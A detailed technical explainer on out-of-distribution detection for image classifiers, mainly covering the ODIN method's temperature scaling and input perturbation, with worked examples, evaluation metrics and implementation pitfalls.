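# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with ODIN, Generalised ODIN and deep ensembles

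## How a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns the classes from labelled examples and then assigns one to any picture it receives, even a picture that belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie, which it should reject rather than label as a dish. In a self-driving car, failing to reject an unfamiliar input could be fatal.

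Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. Three well-known approaches are ODIN, which adjusts the input and outputs of a trained classifier; Generalised ODIN, which trains a classifier with a learned scale; and deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained networks. All three use the numbers in a classifier's last layer.

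### From logits to the softmax score

The last layer outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The softmax score is the largest probability, 0.936.

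If the same classifier is shown a teapot, it might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1, and there is no class for "none of these", so cat, dog and truck share all the probability. If the teapot had matched every class very badly, with logits of −8, −9 and −10, the probabilities would be exactly the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. This discards the overall level of the logits, even though a low level might have been a useful warning.

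### The softmax score as a detector

Much of the evidence on whether the softmax score can detect OOD inputs comes from a few image collections. Researchers train a classifier on one collection and draw OOD inputs from others.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour and only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, spread over 100 classes.
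- TinyImageNet supplies 10,000 test images from 200 ImageNet classes, which experimenters crop or shrink to CIFAR's size.
- LSUN supplies 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of scene, cropped or shrunk in the same way.
- SVHN consists of colour images of street numbers.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes; ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of the classes.

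Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a very simple detector that computes the softmax score for an input and treats a low score as a sign that the input may be misclassified or out-of-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Researchers still use their method as the baseline for evaluating new detectors.

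They trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. The mean softmax score was 91%, which makes no sense as the chance that the answer is right, since the noise contains no digit. Yet real digits generally scored even higher, and in a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher score 90% of the time. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given photographs of scenes, their mean score was 72%, and the CIFAR-10 image scored higher in 95% of pairs. A detector needs only this ranking, so the score is useful even though its level is misleading.

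The ranking fails when the unfamiliar inputs are similar enough to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Its mean score was 93% on words from weblogs, which they describe as atypically close to the training text. Familiar words scored higher than weblog words in only 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

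*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from ReLUs can give a nonsensical input a softmax score arbitrarily close to 100%. ReLUs are very common units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

Such a network, with the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers and a linear output, is piecewise affine. It divides the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x multiplied by an increasingly large number α eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ holds the weights for that class in that region and aₖ is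 its constant. The lead of the class with the largest slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩ then grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

For example, three classes might have slopes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and constants of zero. As the input moves further out in the same direction, the softmax score rises from 0.367 at α = 1, barely above an even split, to 0.665 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem requires a piecewise affine network in which no region gives two classes identical weights, since neither class's score could then outgrow the other's. Hein and colleagues consider this condition on weights very weak for any normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, excluding those that produce exact ties. The condition that matters in practice is that α can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

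In one experiment, researchers scaled up images of uniform noise until normally trained networks gave 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them on every data set tested. Networks can therefore be overconfident on images within the valid pixel range too, though nobody would take these images with a camera.

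The theorem still holds when all logits are divided by a constant, as in ODIN. With a divisor of 1,000, the largest logit's lead of 10 at α = 100 shrinks to 0.01, but at α = 100,000 it is 10 again. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem in principle. They give the example of radial basis function networks, which use distances to the training points and give nearly equal probabilities far from them.

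All this suggests what could go wrong with ordinary photographs, but doesn't reliably predict it. Hein and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean softmax score of 95% on its own test images and 80% on street numbers from SVHN, which is lower but still far too high. They also trained a version to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and images close to them. This reduced the mean score on SVHN to 26%, but the score on CIFAR-100, whose images look like the training data, stayed at 76%.

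### A score, a threshold and two measures

A detector consists of a score s(x) and a threshold τ. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the detector labels x in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ and out-of-distribution if s(x) < τ. The softmax score is one choice of s, and most new ideas in the field are attempts to find better ones. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. To compare scores independently of that choice, researchers mostly report FPR95 and AUROC.

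FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Chance gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. (The letters stand for the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold moves. The area equals that probability.)

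Suppose a detector gives ten inputs these scores:

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.96, 0.91, 0.83, 0.62 |
| OOD | 0.94, 0.71, 0.58, 0.45, 0.37 |

With five familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is set at 0.62. That threshold also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, at 0.94 and 0.71, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one OOD input, in which the familiar input scores higher. The familiar inputs at 0.99 and 0.96 score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.91 and 0.83 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than three. The total is 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%.

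FPR95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring familiar inputs. Raising the single score of 0.62 to 0.72 lowers FPR95 from 40% to 20%, but raises AUROC only from 84% to 88%. A detector can also look good on AUROC and poor on FPR95. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, with SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC was 85%, but FPR95 was 78%, meaning that a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images also let through 78% of the street numbers.

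Some papers report TNR@TPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector correctly rejects at the same threshold. Subtracting it from 100% gives FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy list, catching all five OOD inputs requires a threshold just above 0.94, which also rejects the familiar inputs at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.62. The same ten scores therefore give 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, so it is safer to compare across papers.

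### Calibration, errors and unfamiliar inputs

It is easy to assume that a classifier with trustworthy confidence figures would also be good at spotting strange inputs. That does not follow.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network was substantially more confident than accurate, while the confidence of an older 5-layer network was close to its accuracy. To correct miscalibration, they use temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number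 fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Guo and colleagues assume that test data come from the same distribution as training data, so calibration does not guarantee that a network's confidence will be reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

A classifier that reports confidence 0.8 for every input and is right on 80% of familiar ones is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC as a detector is 50%. Real networks are less extreme, but figures in *RankOOD* (2025) also suggest that better calibration does little for detection. On OOD images that resemble the training classes, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 88.0% to 88.1% for CIFAR-10, from 80.3% to 80.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 83.3% to 83.7% for ImageNet-200. ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature, but a much larger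 one. Its score may no longer be meaningful as a probability, as Yang and colleagues caution, but this isn't a problem for detection.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting a classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs as a separate task from OOD detection. They found the softmax score useful for both, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared detectors that use a network's confidence with detectors that use its internal features. The feature-based detectors were better at finding OOD images but worse at catching mistakes, so adding one to a working system could lower the accuracy of the predictions it accepts. *ImageNet-OOD* shows that the correct test labels also depend on the goal. A photograph of a cat that the model classifies as a dog counts as in-distribution if the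 goal is to find new classes, but should be rejected if the goal is to find the model's errors.

These differences reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data. For example, a blurred picture 32 pixels wide may show a cat or a dog, and no amount of further training would settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would remove it. For example, an animal classifier can give an uncertain prediction for a sharp picture of a tapir only because its training set contained no tapirs. An OOD detector should flag only the tapir, but a single softmax can output 0.5 and 0.5 for both pictures.

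In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use a small experiment to show that the two sources of uncertainty matter in different places. They drew 20 points from the curve y = x³, added random noise, and trained networks to output both a prediction and an estimate of the noise around it. Learning the noise gave better uncertainty estimates than only measuring how much several networks' predictions varied. Combining several of these noise-estimating networks improved the estimates further, especially far from the 20 points, where there was no data from which to learn the noise.

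Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. Methods based on uncertainty, they say, confuse being uncertain with being OOD, and larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty cannot remove the resulting errors. For example, the blurred cat is in-distribution but deserves its low score, while an unknown animal that looks exactly like a cat is OOD but scores high. The objection is logically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how common such cases are, which depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data.

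### Kinds of unfamiliar input

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as the tapir. Under non-semantic shift, which many papers call covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch of a cat when training used only photographs. An input can show both, as a sketch of a tapir would.

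Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the sketch of the cat. Hsu and colleagues count it as OOD. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good system should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, and part of their benchmark penalises detectors that reject such images. Yang and colleagues agree for most purposes, but accept that in medical imaging users may want to reject any input that departs from the training data. Flagging the same image can therefore count as correct in one paper and as a false alarm in another.

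Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs differ from them plainly. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the usual near-OOD sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes as the usual far-OOD sets. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, distinguished the two by type of shift, with only a semantic shift for near-OOD and an obvious change of style as well for far-OOD. This distinction is hard to apply to ImageNet, because almost any image resembles one of its 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means near-OOD is harder on ImageNet by definition.

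The distinction between near and far OOD also explains why figures for the softmax score vary so much. The 88% for CIFAR-10 in *RankOOD* is a near-OOD result, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's 95% was for scene photographs, which would now count as far-OOD. The networks differ too, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of this distinction.

### The three methods side by side

A post-hoc method adds a detector to a trained classifier without retraining it, which is useful when retraining takes a lot of compute. ODIN is post-hoc. Yang and colleagues do not call Generalised ODIN post-hoc because it requires retraining. By the same criterion, a deep ensemble is not post-hoc either, because it requires training additional networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default.

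| Method | What is trained | What happens at test time | Post-hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Nothing beyond the existing classifier | Nudge the input slightly, divide the logits by a large temperature, take the softmax score | Yes |
| Generalised ODIN | One classifier whose logits are class scores h(x) divided by a learned scale g(x) | Take the largest h(x), or g(x), as the score, optionally after nudging the input | No |
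| Deep ensemble | Several networks, each from its own random starting point | Run all of them, average their probabilities, measure the uncertainty of the result | No |

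## ODIN step by step: temperature scaling and input perturbation

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, short for "Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks". ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and moves every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the softmax score. These two small changes made the score a much better detector. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as the OOD data, they reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

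Although ODIN is post-hoc, it needs to calculate gradients inside the network, so it can't run on a classifier that returns only its predictions.

### The procedure

For a classifier with K classes, let z_top be the largest of the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax score at temperature T is

S(x; T) = exp(z_top/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax score. ODIN handles each input x in five steps.

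1. Run x through the network and record the class with the largest logit. This is the classifier's prediction.
2. Divide the logits by T, calculate log S(x; T), and work backwards through the network to find its gradient ∇ log S. The gradient gives, for each input value, how fast log S rises or falls as that value increases.
3. Move every input value by ε in the direction that raises log S. The perturbed input is x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
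4. Run x̃ through the network, divide the new logits by T, and calculate the softmax score S(x̃; T).
5. Accept x as in-distribution if this score is above the threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

The sign function in step 3 keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves by the same distance, however steep its slope. Liang and colleagues write this step as x − ε sign(−∇ log S), which is equivalent because the two minus signs cancel.

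If ODIN accepts the input, the prediction from step 1 stands. ODIN uses the perturbed copy only to compute a detection score, so it does not change the classifier's accuracy. Liang and colleagues' main network, a 100-layer DenseNet in which later layers receive the outputs of many earlier ones, misclassifies 4.8% of CIFAR-10 test images with or without ODIN.

The score tends to be lower for familiar images that are hard to classify. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images and around 82% of the rejected ones. ODIN's false alarms are therefore somewhat less harmful, because they include a larger share of images that the classifier would have got wrong.

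### Why a large temperature helps

Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat, car and truck. Input A is a photograph of a dog, with logits (10, 8, 1, 1), because a dog looks much more like a cat than a vehicle. Input B belongs to none of the four classes and has logits (5, 1, 1, 1). The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the logits of two images that Liang and colleagues examined. For a CIFAR-10 dog, the dog logit was close to the cat logit and well above the vehicle logits, while a TinyImageNet crop had one large logit and the rest close together.

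| Temperature | Score of A (familiar) | Score of B (unfamiliar) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.948 | B |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.711 | A |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.332 | A |
| 100 | 0.2626 | 0.2576 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.25125 | 0.25075 | A |

At T = 1 the detector ranks the images in the wrong order. A logit 9 below the top contributes only exp(−9), or about 0.0001, times as much to the softmax total as the top logit does, so A's score depends almost entirely on how close the runner-up is. The dog scores lower because it resembles a cat, which is a good reason to be less sure of the label "dog" but isn't evidence that the image is unfamiliar. A higher temperature gives the distant classes more influence, so A's large lead over car and truck begins to affect its score.

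To see this in general, write Δᵢ = z_top − zᵢ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_top/T) gives

S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δᵢ/T))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 other classes. When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1)(U₁ − U₂/2T)/T)

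Here U₁ is the mean of the K − 1 gaps and U₂ is the mean of their squares. Since K is fixed, the score S increases with (U₁ − U₂/2T)/T. Liang and colleagues write that S is proportional to this quantity, which is not strictly true, but detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

Input A, the dog, has gaps of 2, 9 and 9, so U₁ is 6.67 and U₂ is 55.3. Input B has three gaps of 4, so U₁ is 4 and U₂ is 16. A larger U₁ raises the softmax score and a larger U₂ lowers it, but U₂ is divided by 2T. At T = 1,000, the U₂ term is 0.028 for A and 0.008 for B, so U₁ − U₂/2T is 6.64 for A and 3.99 for B.

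The approximation shows how raising the temperature changes the ranking, but it poorly estimates how high the temperature must be. It predicts that A overtakes B at about T = 7.4, whereas the exact formula gives about 1.9. At temperatures this low, the gaps are not small compared with T, so the terms the expansion omits matter.

Liang and colleagues show in an appendix that U₂ equals the variance of the gaps plus U₁². For A that is 10.9 + 44.4, and for B it is 0 + 16. So if two inputs have the same U₁, the one with the larger U₂ has lower logits that are more spread out.

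On their CIFAR-10 networks, Liang and colleagues found that familiar images generally had a larger U₁ than unfamiliar ones. Among images with similar U₁, the familiar ones also had a larger U₂. They suggest this is because some training classes, such as dogs and cats, share features, while others, such as dogs and trucks, have little in common. At a low temperature, the larger U₂ lowers the scores of familiar images. Raising the temperature removes most of this effect, while the larger U₁ still raises their scores relative to those of unfamiliar images.

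As T grows without limit, only U₁ affects the ranking, and U₁ has a simple form.

U₁ = K/(K − 1) × (z_top − mean of all K logits)

Because the factor K/(K − 1) is the same for every input, ODIN with a very large temperature and no perturbation ranks inputs by the top logit minus the mean logit. This difference is 10 − 5 = 5 for A and 5 − 2 = 3 for B. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes this as turning the softmax score back into a score in logit space. Detectors that use the top logit alone are closely related.

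Like the ordinary softmax score, this score doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. The teapot's two sets of logits, (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10), still get identical scores, since the top logit is 1 above the mean in both cases.

### Why calibration uses a much milder temperature

The same temperature can't be used for both calibration and detection, because a calibrated score has to match the classifier's accuracy. The DenseNet classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its average confidence should be about 0.95. At T = 1,000, even an input whose top logit exceeds the other nine by 20 on average gets a score of only 0.102, barely above the 0.1 of an even split. Calibration only needs to correct the network's overconfidence, so it uses a temperature much closer to 1.

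For detection, every input's score can sit just above 1/K as long as familiar inputs sit slightly higher.

A calibrating temperature may also be too low to correct the ranking. A and B happen to change places at T = 1.9, but a pair with a smaller difference in U₁ would need a higher temperature. This may partly explain why ordinary temperature scaling raised AUROC by less than one point in the *RankOOD* comparison.

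### Why a small perturbation separates inputs further

Beyond a certain point, raising the temperature no longer changes the ranking, because the inputs are already ranked by U₁. The perturbation adds information about how strongly the score responds to small changes in the input.

A small change δ in the input changes log S by approximately the sum of each input value's slope times its change. ODIN sets each change to +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. This makes every product positive, so log S increases by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is called the 1-norm of the gradient.

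log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

In the first-order approximation, this perturbation raises the score as much as any change can when no input value may move by more than ε. The score therefore rises for every input, and most for inputs with large gradients. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most of the out-of-distribution images they tested. The difference remained when they compared images with the same softmax score, at both T = 1 and T = 1,000.

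In the invented example below, the softmax score alone doesn't separate the two inputs. The example uses ε = 0.002, and T = 1 to keep the scores easy to read.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the perturbation | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1-norm of the gradient | 60 | 12 |
| Rise in log S | 0.120 | 0.024 |
| Score after the perturbation | 0.789 | 0.717 |

A threshold of 0.75 now separates them. A gradient norm of 60 means an average slope of only 0.02, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). An ε of 0.002 is about half a level on the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel brightness, which is far too small to see.

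A large temperature changes what the gradient measures. The exact gradient is

∇ log S = (1/T) Σ pᵢ (∇z_top − ∇zᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of class i at temperature T. At T = 1 the runner-up usually dominates this sum. If the classifier is already 99% confident, the other classes share a total weight of only 0.01, so the gradient is often tiny and the perturbation has little effect. At T = 1,000 all the classes have nearly equal weights, and the step raises the top logit relative to the average of all of them.

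Let L(x) stand for the top logit minus the mean logit. At a large temperature, log S is approximately L(x)/T minus a constant, so after the perturbation ODIN ranks inputs by approximately

L(x) + ε ‖∇L(x)‖₁

In ODIN, the temperature makes L the basis of the ranking, and ε sets how much weight the gradient norm gets beside it. Dividing the logits by 1,000 shrinks the gradient of log S and the differences in log S between inputs by the same factor, so the perturbation's influence on the ranking doesn't change. Some later detectors use a gradient norm as the entire score.

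### Why too large a step hurts

The approximation holds only for small steps. Under the approximation, an ε of 0.05 in the example above would raise log S by 3.0 for the familiar input and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one, giving scores of 14.1 and 1.28. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the actual scores would level off below 1, and the difference that made the perturbation useful could shrink or disappear.

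At T = 1,000 the scores are far below that ceiling, but large steps still cause trouble. In a ReLU network the logits are linear only within each region of the input space. The larger the step, the more borders between regions it tends to cross, and the less reliably the slopes at the starting point predict the logits at the end point. Liang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the worse detection they saw at large ε, attributing it to the second-order and higher terms in the expansion.

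### How the step differs from an adversarial attack

Liang and colleagues took the idea of input perturbation from an adversarial attack published by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, which also moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of a gradient. The attack lowers the probability of the correct class to make the classifier err, so the attacker needs to know the correct label. ODIN moves the pixels the other way to raise the probability of the class the network has already predicted, so it needs no label and works even on inputs that have no correct label.

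A small ε normally leaves the predicted class unchanged. ODIN has to perturb every input, because it isn't known in advance which ones are familiar. A sign error in the code would lower all the scores instead, most of all for familiar images, whose scores the perturbation is meant to raise most.

### How much each part contributes

Liang and colleagues tested each part separately on CIFAR-10 networks. Raising the temperature without perturbation improved detection, but raising it above about T = 100 added little. A suitable perturbation also helped with the temperature left at 1, and combining the two gave the best results overall.

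They plot these effects as curves, but another of their experiments allows a comparison in figures. They tuned ODIN on one collection of unfamiliar images and tested it on the others. For cropped LSUN images, the settings they list are T = 1,000 and ε = 0, so the detector tuned on that collection should show the effect of temperature alone. The detector tuned on cropped TinyImageNet images adds a perturbation, with a listed ε of 0.0014 for the DenseNet and 0.0005 for a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers. The table gives FPR95 for both networks. (iSUN is another collection of scene photographs.)

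| Network | OOD images | Softmax score | T = 1,000 only | T = 1,000 and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| DenseNet | LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| DenseNet | iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
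| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 28.1% |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, shrunk | 35.0% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Wide ResNet | iSUN | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.8% |

Most of ODIN's improvement comes from temperature scaling. Averaged over the five collections, it reduces FPR95 from 37.1% to 10.5% for the DenseNet, and the perturbation reduces it further to 7.3%. For the Wide ResNet, temperature scaling reduces the average from 39.0% to 27.3%, and the perturbation reduces it to 23.5%. The *Unified Survey* also concludes that temperature scaling generally improves separation more than the perturbation does.

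The perturbation still helps on four of the five collections, where it often removes a third or more of the remaining errors. But on cropped LSUN images it raises FPR95 by about six points for both networks. The gradient pattern that justifies the perturbation evidently doesn't hold for those images, at least with these networks.

ODIN can also improve a classifier already trained for out-of-distribution detection. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes a training method that uses generated images near the edge of the training data to better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Adding ODIN to the resulting classifiers improved detection further. The temperature and perturbation size were again chosen on a validation set, but from a coarser list of values.

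### What is proved and what is only observed

Liang and colleagues prove that, without input perturbation, ODIN's detection error tends to a constant as the temperature T grows. The detection error here is the average of the share of familiar inputs rejected (fixed at 5%) and the share of OOD inputs accepted.

The proof replaces the score S with T(K − 1/S), which increases with S, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. As T grows, this quantity approaches (K − 1)U₁, which doesn't depend on T. For input A, it is 13.7 at T = 10, 19.2 at T = 100 and 19.9 at T = 1,000, and the limit is 20. For input B, the values at the same temperatures are 9.9, 11.8 and 12.0, and the limit is 12. Once the temperature is high enough, the detector in effect applies a threshold to U₁, and the share of OOD inputs it accepts settles at a fixed value. This fits the finding that raising the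 temperature above about 100 makes little difference.

The theorem doesn't show that the constant is lower than the error at T = 1. If unfamiliar images had larger values of U₁ than familiar ones, the error would still converge, but to a high value. The theorem also doesn't cover the perturbation. The argument that ODIN improves detection depends on three observed patterns: familiar images have a larger U₁ than unfamiliar ones, a larger U₂ at the same U₁, and a larger gradient norm at the same score. Liang and colleagues observed these patterns on three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and call for a better understanding of why they occur.

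These patterns do not hold in some of their own results. They trained networks on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data. The DenseNet produced very similar logits for an apple, which was a training class, and a red pepper, which was not. In both cases the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. U₁ and U₂ could therefore do little to separate the two, and ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The best temperature for this test was 1 on all three networks, so a large T did not help.

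Results on cropped LSUN images show that the gradient pattern depends on the training data as well as on the unfamiliar images. For all three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best ε for these images was 0, meaning no perturbation. For the same three architectures trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.0038, close to the largest value tested.

Hsu and colleagues also used a 100-layer DenseNet, and tested ODIN*, the version of ODIN that fixes T at 1,000 and chooses ε using familiar images only. ODIN* had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on all eight OOD collections when the network was trained on CIFAR-100, but a lower AUROC on five of the eight when it was trained on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 tests, for example, ODIN* lowered AUROC from 92.1% to 88.2% on cropped TinyImageNet images, whereas Liang and colleagues had seen it rise from 95.3% to 99.1% with ODIN.

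This comparison can't isolate the cause. Hsu and colleagues chose ε differently, so their step may have been too large. They also trained their own networks, whose softmax scores were already worse on these images. The comparison does show that a temperature of 1,000 plus some perturbation doesn't always beat the softmax score, even on the data set for which Liang and colleagues reported the patterns.

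### The units of ε and other details in the code

The easiest mistake to make when implementing ODIN is to get the units of ε wrong. Software usually normalises an image's pixel values before passing them to the classifier, subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. The formula in the paper has no term for this step, so a reader could reasonably apply ε either to the raw pixels or to the normalised values.

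The published values of ε are in pixel units. Liang's published code, *ODIN*, calculates the sign of the gradient for the normalised image, then divides it by each channel's standard deviation before multiplying by ε. Normalising divides pixel values by the same standard deviations, so a change of ε in a pixel becomes a change of ε divided by the standard deviation in the normalised value. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the CIFAR-10 standard deviations in the code are 63.0/255, 62.1/255 and 66.7/255, or about 0.247, 0.244 and 0.262.

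For an ε of 0.0014, the normalised values should move by about 0.0057 in the red channel. Adding 0.0014 directly to the normalised values moves the pixels by only about 0.00035, a quarter of the intended distance. The code still runs and the detector produces plausible scores. This mistake matters when someone copies a published ε, but it is harmless if they tune ε from scratch in the same units and search a range about four times as high.

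In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) run ODIN with the published values of T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. They state that the perturbation acts on the normalised input but don't mention dividing ε by the standard deviations. If they left that step out, their perturbation was several times smaller than the one Liang and colleagues used.

Their results also suggest that a difference of this size can matter. They measured how much a detector's scores would change if it had been fitted on a different sample of training images, and correlated this instability with the scores themselves. On ImageNet, the correlation for ODIN was −0.22 with no perturbation, −0.09 at ε = 0.0014 and almost exactly zero at ε = 0.004. The score's behaviour can therefore change considerably within the range of ε that Liang and colleagues searched, although these correlations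 don't measure detection accuracy.

Software libraries handle the units and default settings differently, so two people who run ODIN with default settings may be testing quite different detectors. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin* accepts the standard deviations as an optional setting, and the library's CIFAR-10 example, pytorch-ood's *ODIN*, looks them up for the chosen network. The default ε in pytorch-ood is 0.05, more than twelve times the largest value Liang and colleagues tried, 0.004. In pixel units, the default is almost 13 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about one level for their maximum. The ODIN function in the detectors library has no named setting for the standard deviations, and its default ε is 0, which leaves only the temperature scaling.

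Liang's code divides the logits by T before calculating the gradient, and again after the second forward pass. Without the first division, the step would follow the gradient at T = 1, where the runner-up class has most of the weight, and many pixels could move in the opposite direction. The code takes the predicted class from the unperturbed input and doesn't force the perturbed pixels back into the valid range. With an ε of 0.004 or less, pixels can fall outside that range by at most one brightness level.

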